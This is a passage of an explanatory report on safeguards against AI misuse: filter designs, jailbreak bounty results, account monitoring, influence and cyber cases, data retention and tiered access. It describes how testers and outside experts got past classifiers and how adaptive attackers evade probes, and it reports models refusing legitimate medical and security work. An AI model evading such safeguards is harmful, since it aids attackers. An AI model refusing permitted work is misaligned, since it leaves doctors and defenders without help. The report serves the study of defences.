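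The participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, while someone making a weapon would have to find out by trying. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could have patched them on its normal service. But a real attacker can take longer than a week and may want the answers far more than a tester wants a $20,000 prize.

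Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs good advice at most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful tester, they suppose that the filtered system gives a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The chance of completing each step is then

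0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

For a process with ten steps, the novice would succeed 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time without filters and 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, of the time with them. So even a leaky filter could prevent most attempts from succeeding. But the model overstates the filter's effect because it treats a failed step as the end of the project, while a real person could ask again. The paper acknowledges this and offers the model only as an illustration.

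### What changed in 2026

Further testing showed that the two filters shared a weakness because each checked only half of the conversation. An answer can look harmless by itself but mean something quite different alongside the request that prompted it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50% more computing, because a larger model now had to process every answer.

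To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic split the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. Since the first stage never refuses an exchange, Anthropic can set it to flag exchanges on slight suspicion without annoying users. About a tenth of the traffic reached the second stage.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe that sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then decides using both scores, weighted nearly equally. The combination works better than either one alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

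The next table compares the four designs. A "serious hole" is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious holes found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
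| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the filter needs less computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version needs about 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. With so small an increase, a company has little financial reason to leave such a filter out.

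The refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, according to the fairer comparison in the table. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, but it compares the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which came from a different system and a small sample. The design without a probe refused even less often.

It is also hard to say how much safer the final version is. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about four serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they found one. That is a good sign, but luck could account for much of the difference because the numbers are so small. Testers also spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak.

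Attacks that get past the filters often make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on a set of very hard science questions, where Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%. It scored 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. A novice would have trouble telling which parts of such answers were wrong. However, the gap between the two scores is worrying because it suggests that a cleverer attack could reduce accuracy less.

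Google has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that simple probes performed poorly on long inputs. A probe that averages its score over a whole document can miss one dangerous paragraph, since ten high-scoring tokens hardly affect the average of ten thousand. Their better designs use the score of the highest-scoring token or short passage instead.

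Google's researchers also combined a probe with a language model. The system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to the language model. When the language model handled about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running the language model on every request. The error bars were wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

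A probe can even outperform a separate language model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested one at the AI developer Reflection AI. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in records of AI agents at work, while a language model that read the same text caught 72.7%. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of a collection of difficult but harmless cases. A filter that refuses whatever it flags would need a false positive rate far below 5% on ordinary traffic.

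### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous requests are so rare that most of the requests a filter blocks will be harmless, even if its false positive rate is very low. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.38% of the rest. The filter would block 95 dangerous requests and about 380,000 harmless ones.

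- Dangerous requests flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless requests flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.0038 ≈ 380,000

Only about one alarm in 4,000 is real. The filter makes few mistakes per request, but it reads a million harmless requests for every dangerous one. People could not sort the alarms by hand, because 380,000 alarms at five minutes each would take more than 30,000 hours.

Suppose a second, more careful classifier rechecks only the flagged requests, confirming 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 90 real alarms and 3,800 false ones. This second stage cuts wrongful refusals by 99%, but the service misses five more dangerous requests.

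The service could instead use the second stage to catch more dangerous requests. Since the first stage no longer refuses anything, the developer can lower its threshold until it flags 99% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. The last row shows the results if the second stage then confirms 97% of the flagged dangerous requests and 1% of the flagged harmless ones.

| Design (all figures invented) | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Harmless refusals per dangerous request stopped |
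|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 95 | 380,000 | 4,000 |
| Same filter, then a careful check | 90 | 3,800 | 42 |
| More suspicious filter, then a careful check | 96 | 50,000 | 520 |

The last design is better than the single filter on both counts. It also resembles Anthropic's final version, which escalates 5.5% of traffic and refuses 0.05%.

This arithmetic assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. A harmless toxicology question that one classifier flags will often be flagged by the next, so the real gain is smaller. This is a good reason to pair a probe with a separate classifier instead of using two similar classifiers. A larger uncertainty is how many dangerous requests a real service receives, which nobody knows. If the invented example had 10,000 of them instead of 100, every ratio in the last column would be about a hundred times better.

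### The cost of wrongful refusals

Average refusal rates are very low because most people never ask about viruses or malware, but they can be very high for people who do so at work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a deliberately broad biology filter. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on standard sets of medical questions. The model refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and 99.4% of 1,122 rare disease cases, in which it had to suggest diagnoses from a list of symptoms. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused almost none of either set.

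Many of the refused cases involved inherited childhood disorders such as phenylketonuria, which have nothing to do with weapons. Rewording the prompt got an answer in only about 9% of the refused cases. The researchers could not see inside the system, so they could not tell which safeguard caused the refusals.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that a very broad filter let the company release the model while it worked on a more precise one. This was better than holding the model back until the precise filter was ready, since doctors who met a refusal could still use another model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% but kept them for dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic could remove that many blocks without much increasing the risk,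 then most of them had not been preventing harm.

Models also refuse legitimate requests from security workers, because these often look just like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Borges, Price and Levinson, 2026) studied how models responded to people doing authorized defensive work. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening systems against attack and 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware. They refused more often when users said they had permission.

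Borges and colleagues conclude that the models respond to alarming words instead of reasoning about intent. That is probably right, but a filter can't rely on claims of permission, since attackers lie. The solution is for the company to verify users' identities outside the conversation.

A refusal does less damage if the user gets some other help. Anthropic now passes many flagged requests from its Fable models to a less capable Opus model and tells the user when it does so. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) may go to the older Opus 4.8, though Opus 5 and 5.5 can still search source code for flaws. This is a sensible compromise because the weaker model can handle much routine work and gives an attacker less help. However, switching has not always worked as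 described. Okonkwo and colleagues logged 1,945 refusals from Fable 5 through its programming interface and found no sign that another model had answered instead.

Filters also make models harder to evaluate. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model's capabilities because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

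More refusals don't necessarily mean more safety. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design tasks. The tasks came in sets of three that differed mainly in whether the target protein was harmless, borderline or dual-use. Refusal rates ran from under 1% to about 95%. The researchers then measured how well each model told the tasks apart:

discrimination = share of dual-use tasks refused − share of harmless tasks refused

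A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more often than its predecessors but caught no more of the dual-use tasks, and its score was 65% lower.

The measure is also flawed because it rewards models for refusing any task that involves a dangerous organism or toxin. For example, one of the dual-use tasks asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the first step towards a treatment. The comparison still shows that models with similar refusal rates can differ greatly in judgment. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, offers further evidence that models can refuse more in the most dangerous areas of biology without refusing more in the rest.

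Whether the remaining refusals are worth it depends on the danger. The last design in the invented example refuses 520 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. That is well worth it to prevent a pandemic, especially when a weaker model answers most of the 520. In ordinary security work, a typical attack does far less harm, and refusing a defender may leave a real system open to attack. A company should therefore let the filter miss more dangerous requests in this area and rely more on knowing its customers.

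### Attackers who keep trying

No filter so far has kept out every determined expert. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Google's probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them, and Kramár and colleagues cite research arguing that doing so may be extremely hard or even impossible.

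Anthropic is more hopeful about probes, because attackers can influence a model's words more easily than its activations. This is plausible, and Google's result doesn't refute it, since Google's probes monitor only the request while Anthropic's monitor the whole exchange. But one successful bounty programme is weak evidence that the advantage will last once attackers have had time to study the new design.

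Filters reliably slow attacks down. Testers who found a universal jailbreak for the separate input and output classifiers needed 27 hours on average. Only one tester found a universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier, and that took 100 hours. An attacker who spends that long will usually set off the filters many times. A company that looks at activity across the whole account, not just at single requests, has a chance to notice the pattern and close the account before the attacker succeeds.

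## How is misuse found when each request looks harmless?

A filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project if each part looks harmless alone. Companies therefore also monitor accounts by recording what users do over days or weeks and searching the records for patterns.

Anthropic banned a user who was buying foreign technology for Russian government and defence customers. The user had Claude look up suppliers, compare prices and write emails about shipments. Anthropic called these requests "individually mundane". The purpose was clear only from briefings in which the user told a director how to get around European trade controls by sending the goods through a third country.

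The dating apps where Claude posed as most of the people were just as hard to spot from a single conversation. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no exchange showed that users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. Misuse is even harder to spot when it is spread over many accounts. One person in Bangladesh used Claude to mass-produce fake news supporting a political party and rotated through 29 accounts, so each account held only a fraction of the evidence.

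Weak signs can add up to strong evidence when a company sees them together. Suppose, as an invented example, that one business account in 10,000 belongs to a smuggler. Hiding one's location is 5 times as common among smugglers as among honest traders, changing the recipient of an order that has already left is 20 times as common, and asking about routes through third countries is 50 times as common. For an account that shows all three signs, the odds are

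(1 ÷ 9,999) × 5 × 20 × 50 ≈ 1 to 2,

or about one chance in three that the user is a smuggler. With the hidden location alone, it would be about one in 2,000. One in three is too low for a ban but high enough for a person to take a look. The real figure would be lower, because the calculation assumes that the signs are unrelated among honest traders, and an honest shipping agent might well show all three.

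The method also fails if the company deletes the first sign before the third appears. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for keeping data, since scanning each interaction and then deleting it isn't enough when sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts.

### From a signal to a ban

An investigation can start with something users write, such as a request that a classifier blocked or a long set of instructions that appears in hundreds of sessions. It can also start with details about the account. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, someone had created the account with a random email address shortly before using it, and its logins came through the same relay servers as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Outsiders also send tips. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central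 African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group.

An investigator can't read thousands of messages for every suspicious account, but a language model can condense each conversation into a few lines, then condense those lines into a description of what the whole account is doing. Anthropic produced a summary for each of the 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A summary can mislead if it repeats the user's cover story. For example, the developers of a platform for virologists had Claude write code that sent biology questions to models with weaker safeguards. They described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals, which sounds like routine software maintenance.

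People then review the most worrying accounts, and they can weigh facts that aren't available to a filter. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Reviewers kept investigating after the block because the applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. They discovered the platform for virologists, which served dozens of life scientists and disguised their location by sending traffic through the United States.

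If the reviewers confirm a violation, the company can warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. A warning suits someone who may have misunderstood the rules, but a serious operator would learn from it that the company is watching. In published threat reports, companies usually ban the accounts involved. Anthropic banned two researchers who were working on venoms and toxins for using Claude from a region it doesn't serve, a violation that is much easier to prove than an intention to build weapons. This is a practical way to act when intent is uncertain, but it would not work against someone doing the same research in a country where Claude is available.

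The company can also tell others what it found. Companies mostly publish technical details, such as web domains, server addresses and the names of fake accounts. In the dating-app case, Anthropic also informed the AI companies whose models had written other messages and edited pictures, and it told Apple and Google how the apps hid some features during app store review. When an operator uses more than one company's models, such sharing can help investigators combine what each company has found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding operators who appeared to do this.

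The last step is to refer the case to the police or another authority. Anthropic referred suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it, and also contacted the victims. An AI company can close an account, but only the authorities can seize a server or arrest someone. Referral is much less useful against people who work for a foreign government, since that government is unlikely to hand them over.

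### Two influence campaigns, found through office work and article pitches

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one run from Russia and the other from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make the propaganda itself. A filter for propaganda would have missed much of this activity, although the progress reports described the campaign in detail. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, told NPR that the operators had used AI to save themselves work and that this helped get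 them caught (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and that some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

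A good deal of harm had occurred by the time OpenAI announced the bans. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school held such an event. After the story reached Poland, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from the country.

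OpenAI rated the campaign at level 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an influence operation has spread. This was the highest rating it had given a campaign it disrupted. The press coverage and the politician's reaction are public, but the evidence that the fake email caused the school event is weaker. It comes largely from the operators, who also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

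The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operators had been placing them for more than a year before the announcement. They also wrote batches of social media comments, which few people noticed.

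Banning the accounts did not remove what the operators had already published. When NPR reported on the case, the website Middle East Monitor had taken down the fake journalists' pages, but posts by another fake journalist were still up in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site.

### A month of break-ins on stolen keys

In the cyber case, from Anthropic's 2026 report, one French-speaking activist used Claude in spring 2026 to attack European political parties, news organizations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The activist used a custom program to search public software packages for API keys, which are codes that let a company's software use Claude at that company's expense. The stolen keys let the activist use Claude without paying, and switching between them mixed the attacks in with the owners' normal traffic.

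Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had breached at least 14 of them. The stolen material totaled 12 to 26 gigabytes and included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from children. The attacker took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management service. The attacker also built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

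Anthropic disrupted the campaign, but only after it had run for about a month. Shutting off Claude can't bring back stolen data or take down a website that someone else hosts. The attacker had also tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring them would have brought the infection back.

This kind of attack is hard to catch by monitoring accounts, because the account belongs to an innocent customer and a check of the customer's identity would find nothing wrong. A change in behaviour can give the thief away, for example if a key normally used to answer questions about hotel bookings is used to probe the website of a political party. To notice this, the AI company needs a record of how the customer normally uses the key.

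### What threat reports leave out

A company can only describe the misuse it has detected, so its reports don't show how much it missed. A company that finds 100 operations may have caught half of 200 or 1% of 10,000. The Nuclear Threat Initiative found it encouraging that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the misuse it described, but this would be true however much Anthropic had missed. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and Anthropic's 832 bans cover one year of cyber misuse. If either number doubled, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a larger team of investigators.

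Companies could roughly estimate how many misuse operations they miss by comparing two separate searches, as biologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose monitoring finds 60 operations and outside researchers find 20, with 12 on both lists. Monitoring caught 12 of the researchers' 20, or 60%, which suggests a total of about 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 operations. The true total would probably be higher, because an operator careful enough to escape monitoring is also likely to escape outside researchers.

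Published cases probably also overrepresent careless people. The person in Bangladesh named a program "fake_news_3.py", and several Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic's systems but told Claude where they worked. Anthropic treats openly stated bad intentions as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated. More skilled operators may divide the work so that no company sees its purpose.

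AI companies also see little of what happens after a user copies text out of the chat window. They have to judge a campaign's effects from news coverage, outside researchers and the operators' boasts. But they may see the campaign while its operators are still preparing it. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency's account, which had supplied about 70 fake news sites, and reported that it had stopped the network before it built a real audience. It is hard to know how much difference the ban made, because the sites had already published at least 8,913 articles with little response, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the influence content it finds attracts few real readers.

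Banned users often come back. The people behind the platform for virologists regained access to Claude within days of the bans in May 2026, and within weeks they were working on the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that OpenAI first reported in October 2024 and that was active again a year later. By then it was also making videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models for different parts of their work, so even a complete record from one company can show only part of an operation.

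Bans are still worthwhile because they force operators to spend time and money on new accounts, and the company learns from each investigation what to look for next. After banning the person in Bangladesh, Anthropic expected new accounts to appear and built detectors for the operation's habits. But the number of bans measures a company's activity, not how much misuse it prevented.

### Zero retention and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

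To look for patterns over time, an AI company has to keep people's conversations, and many customers don't want it to. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move share prices, and drug companies hold safety reports about patients. Strict rules often govern who may see such material.

Many of these customers have contracts with zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under such a contract the AI company analyses each prompt and answer and then discards them. A classifier can still block a dangerous request, but nobody can compare it with earlier requests. The platform for virologists exploited this by using a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. It continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners after Anthropic banned its operators'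 accounts.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30 days of data retention for that model, even from customers with zero-retention contracts. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. On 24 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system had entered public beta.

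With all its options switched on, the system works as follows:

1. The customer stores the record of its use of Claude in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and controls the encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of this record. It looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details.
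3. If the software finds something, it alerts the customer. The customer's own staff read the conversations and decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee needs to see them.

The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic's announcement.

This arrangement suits an honest customer with a dishonest employee or a stolen key. The customer wants to stop the misuse, and its staff can tell an unusual project from a criminal one more easily than Anthropic can. But the customer has to provide people to read the alerts, and a small security team may fall behind.

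The arrangement works much less well if the customer is the one misusing Claude, because the alert goes to the culprit. A reseller also has a reason to ignore alerts, since acting on one could mean losing a paying user. The safeguard therefore depends on Anthropic choosing its customers carefully.

Sending alerts to each customer separately may also make it harder to investigate an attacker who switches between keys stolen from several companies, because each company would learn only about its own key. Anthropic could link the cases without reading any conversations if customers agreed to report confirmed ones to it, with a few technical details. Requiring these reports would be a reasonable condition for using the strongest models, because other customers are at risk too.

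While the system was being prepared, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. For some months, it accepted the monitoring gap that its June rule was meant to close. This exception is easier to defend for a large bank than for a reseller, but it shows how much commercial pressure can affect a safeguard.

### The surveillance objection

A company that monitors accounts stores and searches the conversations of very many people who have done nothing wrong. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, divorces and politics, often more frankly than they would ask another person. Hackers could steal the conversations, a court could order the company to hand them over, and a government could press it to search for critics as well as criminals. People who know someone may read their questions may also stop asking embarrassing ones, including those where a good answer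 would help them most.

The signals can point to the wrong people. A hidden location and an anonymous email address are typical of a covert operation, but also of a journalist or dissident in a country that censors the internet. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

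One reply from companies is that they limit what they do with the data. Anthropic states that it has never trained its models on business customers' data without explicit permission, and that it introduced the 30-day rule purely for security. This answers the fear that monitoring is an excuse to collect training data. It doesn't help if someone steals the records, and customers have to trust that the policy will last. Anthropic changed its retention terms for its strongest models twice in about three months, although the second change gave business customers more privacy.

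A second reply is that software does nearly all the reading. This is a real protection, since few people mind a spam filter scanning their email. But automatic scanning can still do harm if a false alarm leads to a ban or a call to the police, so a person should check the evidence first. For a business that uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that person can be one of its own employees, while an ordinary user has to accept a stranger at the AI company.

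Private users have also gained less from the compromise. Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on its consumer plans before June. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise plans who use its strongest class of models. The difference is partly practical, since most private users have no cloud storage of their own and no security staff to receive an alert. But large companies also got better terms because, unlike a single subscriber, they could threaten to take their business elsewhere.

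The most convincing defense of storing records is that some serious misuse can't be found without them. Without stored records, Anthropic would have had little chance of telling the activist's break-ins from the normal traffic of the companies whose keys had been stolen. Storing records for 30 days and searching them automatically is justified for attacks of that kind and for misuse involving weapons. The case is weaker for influence campaigns, where the harm is usually smaller and the company has to make judgments about political speech.

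Companies could make the effect on innocent users easier to judge by publishing how many accounts their staff read, how many of those showed no misuse, and how many bans they reversed on appeal. Few people would object if reviewers read 1,000 accounts to find 800 misusers, but a company that read 100,000 to find the same number would need either better signals for choosing accounts or a strong justification for reading so many.

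## Who should be allowed to use the most dangerous capabilities?

Filters block some requests from honest security workers and biologists. An AI company can avoid some of these refusals through tiered access, which means checking who users are and giving those it trusts abilities that it withholds from the public. By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all doing this with their strongest models.

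### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above the ordinary service. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission or search for unknown flaws. OpenAI currently sets these rules:

| | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
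| Who can apply | No application needed | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Organisations only |
| GPT-6 Sol | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Normal refusals | Normal refusals, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Normal refusals | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
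| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with a separate approval |

The two tiers remove different safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue turned off the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusal training in place. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested both models on advanced requests, such as getting around a login or turning an ordinary account into one with full control. Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% through Blue, so Blue made almost no difference for this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

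In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a program that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complies. A hired tester could use the program to show a client what a thief might take, but a thief could also use it to log in as the victim.

GPT-6 Cyber followed in November 2026, at first for a handful of Red customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of which were new. OpenAI rates the model Critical for cyberattacks, as it does Astra.

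Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that the security company Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, though GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. If that is right, Astra already has much of the skill, and the public version differs mostly in which requests it refuses. Tiered access therefore depends on the ordinary filters, because someone who jailbreaks the public version of Astra may get much of what a Red customer has to apply for.

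### How a user gets access and loses it

An organisation that applies to Daybreak may have to describe its security work, the tasks it wants help with and the account it will use. It may also have to supply evidence of its identity. OpenAI weighs the risk against the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Paying for a subscription doesn't guarantee approval.

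The extra access is off by default, even after approval. An administrator chooses which employees or projects may use it, and it then has to be turned on. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and can't resell the access or build it into a product for their own clients.

Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also normally come from a network OpenAI has approved, so a stolen key won't work from the thief's own computer. Customers with zero data retention must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before they can use the model through the API.

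For biology, OpenAI looks more closely at how the applicant runs its organisation. OpenAI's *Request access* says that organisations applying to use GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life scientists, must have legitimate research with a clear public benefit, good governance, and secure systems. They need a named person who is accountable for safety, protections against misuse by their own staff, and a rule that only people with an approved need get access. Whoever submits the form also goes through a government ID check.

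OpenAI then monitors accounts for signs of misuse, including work that doesn't match the approved purpose. A vaccine company that asked for help breaking into a bank would raise suspicion, though a security firm making the same request might not. Asking about purpose in advance gives investigators something to compare later behaviour with.

If OpenAI finds a problem, it can ask for more information, monitor the customer more closely, narrow the access or revoke it. A separate programme gives verified biologists access to OpenAI's general models. Under its terms, set out in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer must report any suspected misuse or break-in within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

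### Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws, to an initial group of around 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that most of them were US companies and that Anthropic added about 150 organisations around the world in June. Partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

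OpenAI planned to admit many more people to its own programme that April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported plans for thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The two companies were releasing different models, so these numbers don't show which was more careful.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security workers a single level of access to less powerful models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three new tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1. The tiers differ in the work they allow, as 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, a Korean news report, explains:

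- Defense access covers work such as running a security centre and analysing flaws, and is open to public bodies, companies and universities.
- Red Team access adds simulated attacks but restricts work that could cause damage on a large scale.
- Specialized access is for a few organisations that test the protections of power grids, aviation, telecommunications, interbank transfers and government networks. Glasswing partners moved into this tier automatically, and Anthropic vets new applicants together with the US government.

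LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. This slightly overstates what the Red Team tier offers, since some restrictions remain, but members do accept closer surveillance in return for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's earlier rules required members to let the company retain their data.

Access to GPT-Rosalind also comes in tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier, which uses an older model for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and a Research tier for more advanced biology. Only a limited set of organisations in the Research tier can use GPT-Rosalind-6, which customers see as "GPT-6 Rosalind Research". Discovery customers need another review to move to the Research tier.

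OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the model's safeguards. It was the main safeguard for the previous model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained that model to answer sophisticated biology questions and used no automatic filter to block dangerous answers as they appeared. The model would still refuse plainly malicious requests for help with a weapon, and OpenAI monitored how customers used it.

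This helps honest virologists a great deal, but a wrongly approved customer faces few other barriers. OpenAI's choice is easier to defend in biology than it would be in cybersecurity. Making a biological weapon takes a long time in a laboratory, so investigators may notice the project before anyone gets hurt, whereas an attacker can use a new software exploit within minutes. Even so, OpenAI can't take back an answer once a customer has copied it. A filter that blocked only the few most dangerous topics would hardly affect most Rosalind users.

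### Checks on people who rent computing power

Anyone turned away by every AI company can still rent computers and train or run a model themselves. Some people therefore want sellers of computing power, which are mostly cloud companies, to do know-your-customer checks too, verifying who a customer is and who controls the account. These sellers may not know what a customer's program does, but they know how many chips the customer rents and who pays.

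A rough calculation shows who such a check would affect. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours, at a cost of roughly $14 million. Few customers place orders of that size, so a cloud company could afford to examine each one carefully.

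Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) makes a four-part proposal for governments to expand these checks and agree on a common international baseline.

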